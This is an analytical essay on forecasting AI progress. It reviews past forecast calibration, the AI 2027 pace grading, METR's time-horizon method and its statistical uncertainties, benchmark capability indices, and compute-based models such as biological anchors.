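| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
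| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technological advance as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

Overall, about 77% of the intervals contained the outcome, close to the 80% that should have. This is better than people usually manage. But only about a third of the participants gave usable intervals, and they may have been the more careful ones. The 906 intervals also concern only seven outcomes, so one unusual year could have made the same people look much better or worse.

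The median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median of forecasts made before the announcement was well below the final result. The median of those made afterward was somewhat above it, because participants overreacted to a single impressive model.

The forecasters did worst on revenue. Many had assumed it would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but tripling the correct figure would still have produced a forecast of only $19 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or similar weapons from medium to high, which it did. They expected the public to worry about AI more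 than it did. There was no significant difference in accuracy on the benchmarks between those who expected human-level machines before 2030 and those who expected them later. The tournament's result on long-run risks was similar.

### Forecasts for 2026

AI again progressed faster than most forecasters expected over the following year. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions by superforecasters, researchers, company leaders and himself. On a forecasting panel in August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

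Most of the panel also expected AI's time horizon, at an 80% success rate, to reach three hours by the end of 2026. AI passed that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning at a combined rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies reached $100 billion by July. Only company leaders were generally too optimistic. Todd suggests that readers could have done well by expecting whatever the leaders promised in six months to arrive in six to eighteen months.

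Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged what a steady trend looks like on a benchmark. When scores grow by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is followed by rises to 8% and then 16%, whereas someone who thinks in percentage points expects 6% and then 8%. He says that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were better.

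Todd is hardly a neutral judge, since he chose what to score and had publicly argued that AGI might come by 2030. But many of his comparisons use numbers that other people wrote down in advance, and he also reports the cases that count against his argument. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and his own forecast that the leading companies would reach a revenue rate of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

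Some forecasts for 2026 were out of date within weeks. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted how long the software tasks that AI could complete with 50% success would be by the end of the year, measured by the time they take people. Her median for this "time horizon" was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. The best model measured at that point had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 by December. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) explains why she soon abandoned her forecast. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, and it could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 test tasks that take people more than eight hours. Her new guess for December was over 100 hours.

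Cotra's January percentiles implied roughly a 1% chance of a result above 100 hours, assuming the upper half of her distribution followed a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, as is commonly assumed for quantities that grow by multiplication. A month later she thought such a result more likely than not. We may never know which forecast was right, because the test has too few long tasks. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Cotra doubted that her colleagues at METR, the organisation that runs the test, could build harder tasks fast enough. In January she had also given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this was rather high, but after Opus 4.6 it again seemed about right to her.

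### Famous problems in mathematics

Forecasters were furthest off about mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and it reported the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. One question was when AI would solve a long-standing problem of the same rank as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054.

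AI solved one of these problems in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. OpenAI's solution was to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. On 20 November the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result on the same problem. That day Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's model. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which computers can check each step of an argument. *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (The Innovation Insights, 2026) reports that the proof passed when independent mathematicians ran several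 checking programs on it the day after its release.

The survey median was therefore about 28 years too late. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports forecasts from the panel Todd had joined. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more. Todd had given 7% by December 2027, because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

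A single outcome is weak evidence of poor calibration, so the panel's forecast could have been reasonable even though its central date was more than a decade off. But that does not excuse anyone who planned around 2054, or the late 2030s, as the expected date.

### Grading *AI 2027* by its pace

AI 2027 is a story with hundreds of details, which makes it hard to score as right or wrong. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) instead measured how fast the world was moving along the path they had described. They gave each numerical prediction a multiplier, where 1x meant reality was keeping up with the story and 0.5x meant it needed two years to go as far as the story went in one. In February 2026, their overall figure was about 65% of the story's pace.

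They then recalculated the story's dates. In *AI 2027*, AI advances from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, which was 21 to 33 months away when the story came out. At 65% of the story's pace, the advance would start after 21/0.65 ≈ 32 months and end after 33/0.65 ≈ 51 months, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought even this was too early because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved the dates to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

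The 65% is an average of widely varying results. The story predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it only reached 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in about October 2025, four months later than predicted, while its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%.

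The grade for *AI 2027*'s forecast of time horizons depended on which version of the forecast was used. The graph published with the story contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace predicted by that graph, but at 104% of the pace predicted by a central run of the model behind the story.

By July 2026, new data had raised the overall estimate to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90%. By the simple arithmetic above, the story's final year would then start between March and October 2027. Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period, but points out that it was too cautious about revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

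*AI 2027* used its authors' most likely dates, which were earlier than their medians, so a pace somewhat below 100% of the scenario's is about what they should have expected. But they were grading their own work, and they could only grade the early part. Revenue, computing power and benchmark scores were already rising when they wrote it, and someone who expected AI to level off in 2028 might have predicted similar figures for 2025. The claim that made the scenario famous, that automated research would lead to superintelligence within about a year, remains untested.

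### Were the medians wrong or the intervals too narrow?

If a forecaster's medians are biased, outcomes will mostly fall on one side of them, and she should shift her whole distribution. If her medians are sound but her intervals are too narrow, outcomes will fall outside the intervals too often on both sides, and she should widen the distribution.

In the 2022 tournament, AI progress was consistently faster than the median forecasts, which suggests that the medians were biased. But the participants were also too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture. Taken together, the forecasts erred in both directions, as with solar and nuclear power, which suggests that the forecasters should have been less confident in general.

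The 2025 benchmark forecasts show little sign of either fault. Four medians were too low and one was too high, but two of the four low ones were nearly exact. Revenue is the clear exception. In 2026 the errors were one-sided again. By Todd's count, the outcomes for three of his five panel forecasts fell inside his intervals, and the other two forecasts were much too slow. Cotra put too little probability on high values, given how quickly one new model changed her mind.

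When a forecast's range is wide, its median can change a lot and still fall within the original range. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder moved two and a half years earlier, from mid-2032 to January 2030, while his 10th percentile stayed in mid-2027. The new median was well inside his earlier range, which matters more for decisions about the 2030s than whether his median was right.

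### Do past underestimates justify a correction?

This record gives some reason to move today's forecasts earlier. Forecasters underestimated benchmark progress in 2021, 2022 and 2026, in contests with different organisers and participants, and Todd's two explanations describe habits that other people may still have.

However, some of the apparent bias comes from which forecasts can already be graded. An early success in 2026 could prove wrong a researcher who predicted an achievement for 2054, but a delay can't yet prove wrong one who predicted a different achievement for 2030. When progress is fast, forecasts that were too slow are therefore proved wrong first. Questions about a score on a fixed date, such as those in the 2025 survey, don't have this problem, and they show a much weaker bias.

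Forecasters have also changed their methods and their dates. Todd corrected his mistakes in late 2025, and by August 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder earlier again, to November 2027. Anyone who moved this new date even earlier because his old one was too late would be counting the same evidence twice. Corrections can also go in the wrong direction or too far. Kokotajlo had moved his AGI median later before he began moving his dates earlier, and the people who answered the FrontierMath question after o3 overcorrected.

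Even if one-year forecasts are biased, forecasters could not use that bias to work out how many years to take off a forecast for 2035. The recent errors come mostly from one period, in which AI moved onto a faster trend and stayed there. Over ten years that trend could speed up again or end. The correction would also have to differ by subject, because forecasters who were too cautious about benchmarks and revenue were about right on jobs and GDP.

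A safer way to learn from the record is to ask which view of AI progress it supports. Suppose that in early 2025 a forecaster thought the faster trend equally likely to last or to fade. Suppose also that she would have expected results like those of the next 18 months with 60% probability if it lasted and 15% if it faded. Her probability that it would last should now be

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.15) = 80%.

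Her median for most milestones will move earlier, possibly by years. But she should still give 20% to the slower trend and the late dates that follow from it, and the 80% is only the probability that the faster trend has lasted until now.

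## What can extending a trend tell us?

A forecaster can plot AI's past capabilities over time, draw a line through the points and extend it. This requires a measure that has risen steadily for years without reaching its maximum. The time horizon comes closest to meeting this requirement, and many AI forecasts now start from it. METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, introduced it in March 2025.

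### From human task times to a trend line

METR begins with a set of tasks. The set it used for most of 2026 has 228, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each comes with full instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR then finds out how long the tasks take people. It pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The geometric mean of two hours and eight hours is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, so one very slow attempt raises it less than it would raise an ordinary average. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity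 of AI time horizons* (2026).

Next, each AI model attempts every task, usually six to eight times. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, p, to the time t that the task takes a person:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

METR chooses the h and β that best match the model's passes and failures. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6. The curve then gives the model a 98% chance of success on a one-minute task and a 40% chance on a 24-hour task. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is about 70 minutes here.

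Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line, which on this scale means exponential growth. The slope gives the doubling time. The earlier steps don't use release dates, so, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the exponential growth is an empirical finding and not an assumption of the method.

### The latest figures and how far to trust them

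METR originally estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It later estimated a faster doubling time of 129 days for the period after 2023, with a 95% confidence interval from 104 to 158, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which gives new estimates based on an updated set of tasks, some of them much longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

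Any one model's horizon is much less certain than these figures suggest. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, who helped develop the method, wrote in a note for METR that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

The intervals are widest for the best models because METR has few long tasks. To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model fails about half the time, and until November it had none longer than 30 hours. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, its 50% point falls near or beyond the end of the data, and the estimate depends heavily on the formula used to fit the curve. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

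Reasonable changes to the analysis have large effects. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut this to about 7 hours, almost entirely because it removed a handful of research tasks on which the model had done very well. In a separate test, METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed. This improved the model's results but lowered its estimated horizon to 9 hours, because the fitted curve became steeper.

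The task lengths are also noisy, and the longest are probably overestimates, since the highest values in noisy data usually are. METR roughly estimates that correcting for this would lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Metavert also reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

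Measurement error affects the doubling time less than it affects the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 is only about five months of progress, which hardly matters to a forecast for the 2030s. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, a bias that remains untested.

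Nguyen and Fithian found that human time is an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes, so some of the speed-up after 2023 may have come from its successors crossing this easy stretch. There may be other easy or hard stretches among tasks that take months, but nobody can identify them until AI systems attempt such tasks.

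### What a doubling time implies five and ten years ahead

A horizon that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) in T months. The table compares the recent doubling time, rounded to four months, with METR's original figure of seven months.

| Years ahead | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33,000-fold | 380-fold | 86 |
| 10 | 1.07 billion-fold | 145,000-fold | 7,400 |

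METR counts a month as 167 working hours, so a year is about 2,000. If the horizon is 40 hours at the end of 2026, it reaches just under 8 working years by the end of 2031 at the slower pace and about 650 at the faster one. By the end of 2036, it reaches about 2,900 working years at the slower pace and about 21 million at the faster one, and it is hard to say what either would mean.

Even if the recent trend were certain to continue, the range of plausible forecasts would be wide. If the doubling time is 104 days, the horizon grows about 190,000-fold in five years, and if it is 158 days, about 3,000-fold. As with solar prices, a small error in the estimated rate leads to a larger error in the forecast with each additional year.

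The assumed doubling time affects predicted dates far less than predicted horizons. The AI Futures Project's work on the Automated Coder has made a horizon of 125 years a common threshold. Getting there from 40 hours takes 12.6 doublings, which would end in early 2031 at four months per doubling and in the spring of 2034 at seven. The predicted horizons for the end of 2031 differ 86-fold between these two rates, but the predicted dates for reaching the threshold differ by only about three years. Forecasters will usually do better to predict when AI will reach a given horizon than what the horizon will be in a given year.

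### Four curves that fit equally well

All this assumes that the doubling time stays constant, and the data do not show that it will. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis from early 2026, used Bayesian statistics, in which an analyst starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it with data. METR estimates each model's horizon separately and then fits a line to the results. The reanalysis did both steps together, with a method that examiners have used since the 1960s to compare students who sat exams of unequal difficulty. The method assigns each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty. Difficulty rises with the time a task takes people, but it also varies at random because tasks of the same length may not be equally hard.

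The analyst then let ability change over time along four different curves.

- On the linear curve, ability rises by the same amount each year. Since ability corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon, this is ordinary exponential growth.
- On the quadratic curve, ability rises faster and faster, so the doubling time keeps shrinking.
- The power-law curve can speed up or slow down. Fitted to METR's data, it sped up.
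- The saturating curve is an S-curve, on which ability levels off at a ceiling.

All four curves fit the data about equally well. Their scores differed by at most about six points on a standard measure of how well a model predicts data it was not fitted to, and they were almost equally well calibrated. But they gave very different forecasts. The table gives the average dates at which each curve reaches two horizons at 50% success, with 95% intervals in brackets.

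| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power-law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The analyst calculated each interval by assuming that its curve is correct. Someone who does not know which curve is right has to consider any date from mid-2028 to late 2033, and also the possibility that AI never reaches that level. Each interval is too narrow even if its curve is right, because the analyst treated the human task times as exact.

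The linear curve gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). METR's November figure of 3.6 months is slightly below this range, but it is weak evidence that the trend is accelerating rather than following the linear curve, because it comes from a different set of tasks and lies inside the interval of METR's earlier estimate.

Theory offers some help in choosing a curve. Kwa thinks there is a good argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, since it could do a task of any length that people can. If so, growth must at some point become faster than exponential, but the argument doesn't establish when. Kwa notes that changing the setting for how quickly growth accelerates in the AI Futures Project's model can move its forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. There is little data for choosing that setting. The reanalysis also tried a curve on which ability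 becomes infinite at some date, but the data left the estimate of that date almost unchanged from the starting assumptions.

Kwa responded to the reanalysis by pointing out that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019. He expected the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period best. The analyst refitted all four curves to all the available data, and their scores were even closer, within about three points of each other. But the longer dataset has a visible kink around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, which no single smooth curve fits well. Anyone who extends a smooth curve for ten years is assuming there won't be another kink.

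They also disagreed about reliability. The reanalysis claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long because METR considered only tasks of typical difficulty for their length. If a model passes the typical two-hour task 80% of the time, its success rate can be at most 20 points higher on an easier two-hour task but up to 80 points lower on a harder one, so its average over all two-hour tasks is below 80%. Kwa answered that METR's method comes close to averaging over all the tasks. For a model that Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, the reanalysis gave an 80% horizon of about 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for randomly chosen ones. METR's own figure was 42 minutes.

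Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar Bayesian model. He agreed that randomly chosen tasks were the right standard, but his 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the reanalysis had treated errors in guessed task lengths as real differences in difficulty, since people had completed only about five of the thirty longest tasks. The analyst withdrew the claim about what METR measures and conceded that estimates of 80% horizons still depend mostly on prior assumptions.

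This dispute matters less for long-range forecasts than the choice of curve. Counting randomly chosen tasks instead of typical ones delays the forecast date for a 125-year horizon at 80% success by 10 months on the quadratic curve and 20 months on the linear one.

### Why the early part of an S-curve hides its ceiling

Many things that grow exponentially eventually slow down and level off, and AI may do the same. The early part of the curve contains almost no information about where the ceiling is.

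On the standard S-curve, a quantity H with a ceiling K has a proportional growth rate of r × (1 − H/K), where r is the initial rate. While H is far below K, the bracket is almost 1 and growth looks exponential. Suppose the time horizon is now 40 hours. If it will level off at 1,000 hours, about six months of work, its growth rate should already be 4% below the initial rate. If it will level off at 10,000 hours, about five years of work, the rate should be 0.4% below. METR knows the doubling time only to within about 20%, so it cannot distinguish these two futures from each other or from growth without limit.

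The warning of a ceiling would also come late. If the ceiling were 1,000 hours, growth would not slow by 20% until the horizon reached 200 hours, which would take most of a year at the recent pace. Forecasters would then need several more measurements to be sure the slowdown was not noise.

An S-curve shows no sign of a slowdown in its early part, so the lack of one so far is a weak reason for METR to call an S-curve a poor fit. The saturating curve in the reanalysis also fitted about as well as the others. METR warns, more convincingly, that small differences in the early data can produce wildly different ceilings, so a fitted ceiling is not very reliable. A forecaster who expects AI to level off before 2036 needs a reason other than a fitted curve, such as a limit on chips, electricity or money.

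### How benchmarks fill up, and how an index helps

Scores on a benchmark also follow an S-curve, but the ceiling is a known limit of the test, so AI progress can continue unchanged after scores reach 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that most benchmarks reach this point within a few years of their introduction, and some within months. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined many benchmarks into one scale that covers a wider range of capabilities than any single benchmark. Epoch AI now uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

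They assume that each model has a capability C, that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and that the model's score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Suppose an easy and a hard benchmark both have a slope of 1, and an old model scores 90% on the easy one and 10% on the hard one. By the formula, the old model is 2.2 units above the easy benchmark and 2.2 below the hard one, so the benchmarks are 4.4 units apart. A new model that scores 50% on the hard benchmark is 2.2 units better than the old model and should score about 99% on the easy one. The same improvement therefore adds forty points on the hard benchmark but only about nine on the easy one. If enough models have taken several benchmarks, researchers can link benchmarks from different years and compare models that have no test in common.

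Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The leading models' capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The rise was close to a straight line, although the method uses no dates. Capability also predicted METR's time horizons fairly well. By the researchers' conversion, a gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6, so the horizon doubles roughly every four months. Extending the line to October 2028 gave a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

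The agreement with METR is reassuring but not independent confirmation, because the researchers used METR's horizons to make the conversion. The index's units also mean little by themselves, and a single score doesn't show how models' strengths differ. For example, Anthropic's models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. The newest benchmarks may also look harder than they are, since too few models have done well on them to estimate their difficulty precisely.

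A more basic limit is that an index can only combine tests that already exist. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, thinks extending trends is often reliable for tasks AI can already do a little, but unreliable for tasks it can't do at all. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could do. The table didn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions, so anyone who had extended its trends to 2025 would have missed most of what mattered by then. Erdil thinks this leads forecasters to underestimate change over ten years. It could also lead them to overestimate it, if the tasks without a trend turn out to be the hard ones.

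### How forecasters handled the faster trend

By 2025 forecasters could see that time horizons were growing faster than before, but they could not tell whether this would last. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated in August that the doubling time had dropped from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. He had thought that horizons might reach eight hours by then. GPT-5, which had just come out, had a horizon of a little over two hours, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before.

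In early 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning had driven much of the speed-up. A company can increase reinforcement learning very quickly when it uses a small share of the company's computing power, but once that share is large, it can grow only as fast as the total. This is a sensible reason to expect a slowdown, but it had not come by November 2026, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year.

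Like Todd, others compromised between the old trend and the new one. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4.8 hours in November 2025. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to 16 hours a year later, and doubling every four months to 38. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that she reached her January median of 24 hours by taking the long-run trend and adding something in case the faster pace was real. METR's November figure of about a working week matches the faster trend and falls at her 80th percentile. Her revised guess of more than 100 hours now looks too high. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so neither comparison is exact.

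The faster trend may apply only to some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. It found no acceleration on a fourth measure, but there was too little early data to be sure.

Forecasters now face the same problem with a newer speed-up. METR found that the capability of Anthropic's models, measured on a combined index, had risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval for this speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew the graph and found that the points also fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models,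 followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one.

The two readings imply the same capabilities today but different ones in 2031, because a jump adds to the total only once while a steeper slope keeps adding to it. If the slope is itself getting steeper, AI could be superintelligent within a year, according to a calculation that Cotra (2026) calls naive in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Choosing between these readings requires evidence about why progress sped up, which can't be found in the graph.

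### What would a horizon of years mean?

Suppose the trend continues and some model in the early 2030s has a horizon of three years. That model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled newcomer three years, provided the tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions and a clear test of success. It would not need to work alone for three years, since AI is usually several times faster than people at the tasks it completes. It also could not do everything that a person can do in three years.

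Few such tasks exist. Kwa points out that most projects lasting months involve other people, while METR's tasks at the time were all self-contained and involved no exchanges with a person. He therefore thinks there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or do the whole job without feedback.

Evidence suggests that horizons are much shorter on real work than METR's trend implies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that extrapolations of METR's horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reports for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as the one Google reports. If the gap stayed constant, real work would lag the trend by less than two years at the recent pace. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June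 and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continued, METR's trend would become less and less useful for predicting ordinary research work. Still, five months is a short period, and Naam compared the companies' figures with estimates derived from Epoch's index, not with direct measurements by METR.

Tests that require judgement support the same conclusion. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index.

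Cotra suggests that long time horizons might matter less than they seem to, because a project that takes years is mostly a collection of shorter jobs that can be divided among several people, unlike an hour of debugging. If AI systems could consistently complete 80-hour tasks, some could manage the others, and together they might make continuous progress on projects of any size. She doubts this would fully work, because people on a large project also need to understand the project as a whole, but she thinks it might work for a surprising range of software.

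Forecasters therefore disagree about which threshold AI has to reach as well as how fast AI is approaching it. A threshold of 125 years is more than 3,000 times as long as one of 80 hours, a difference of 11.6 doublings. Those doublings would take almost four years if horizons double every four months, and almost seven years if they double every seven months.

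## Can models of what drives progress narrow the range?

A trend line shows how fast AI has improved but not why, so forecasters can't tell from it when the cause is about to weaken. Some therefore start from the inputs to AI: computing power, better algorithms, data, electricity, research labour, and the money that pays for them. They estimate how fast each input will grow, how much capability that growth will add, and how much capability a milestone requires.

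Many of these models multiply the computing power used to train an AI by the gain from better algorithms to get *effective compute*. If a company trains an AI with four times as much computing power as before, and its new algorithms need only a third as many calculations for the same result, its effective compute grows twelvefold. Data, electricity and money usually limit growth in computing power, while researchers supply the better algorithms.

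### Biological anchors

The best-known early model of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She wanted to know when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so she used the brain as a guide.

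Cotra estimated that the brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. Her lowest anchor was the computation a brain performs by the age of 32, which is about 10^24 operations over a billion seconds. Her highest was all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10^41 operations. She gave most weight to anchors in between, which estimated the computation needed to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain. She then projected chip prices, algorithms and budgets to estimate when someone could afford that training, and her median date was about 2050.

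In 2022 she moved it to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. One reason was that she now had a lower bar in mind, AI that could automate AI research.

The anchors span 17 powers of ten, and Cotra had to weight them by judgement. In 2022, Google trained a model called PaLM with more than 10^24 operations. It did not transform the world, which is evidence against the lowest estimates. But no experiment has shown how much more computation transformative AI would need.

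### How long the inputs can keep growing

The supply of inputs is easier to forecast than the amount a milestone requires. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, estimates how fast each input has been growing or will probably grow.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power for the largest training runs | 4–5x |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | 3x |
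| Training data | 2.7x |
| Total capacity of the leading AI chips in use | 2.3x |
| Electricity for frontier AI | 2.1x |

If these trends last until 2030, the largest models of that year will take about 1,000 times as much computing power to train as those of 2025. The chips for such a model would cost around $200 billion and need gigawatts of electricity, approaching the average demand of a large city. Epoch AI examined each input and found no compelling reason why growth should stop before 2030. High-quality human writing may run short, but companies can also train on images, video and AI-generated text. The most likely causes of a slowdown are investors losing confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or power. Progress could beat the trend if AI takes over much of the research.

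On these figures, growth must slow later, because the largest training runs are growing about twice as fast as the total supply of chips. This is possible for now because a single run used only about 2.5% of the world's capacity in 2025. If that share doubles every year, it reaches 40% in 2029 and 80% in 2030, and by early 2031 one training run would need every leading AI chip in the world. Companies need most of those chips to serve customers, so the slowdown should begin sooner. After that, training runs can grow no faster than the chip supply, which can't keep growing 2.3-fold a year for long either. A $200 billion cluster is already close to 1% of American GDP, and one ten times as expensive would be very hard to justify.

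Epoch AI does not use its projections to predict when general intelligence will arrive. It points out that on some tasks, such as proving a substantial new theorem without help, AI shows no measurable progress until a breakthrough. OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. A forecaster can know the inputs to AI progress quite well and still fail to predict the capabilities they will produce.

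### Why a slowdown produces an early peak and a long tail

Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone needs up to 12 more powers of ten of effective compute than AI has at the end of 2026, with every amount in that range equally likely. Suppose also that computing power grows 4.5-fold a year and that better algorithms multiply its effect by 3.5 each year. Effective compute then grows about 16-fold a year, or 1.2 powers of ten. That is a tenth of the range, so the milestone has a 10% chance of arriving in each year from 2027 to 2030.

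If growth slows to 0.4 powers of ten a year after 2030, because chips and money are short and researchers have fewer chips for experiments, the chance per year falls to 3.3%.

| | Growth continues | Growth slows after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by the end of 2030 | 40% | 40% |
| Median | End of 2031 | End of 2033 |
| 90th percentile | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |

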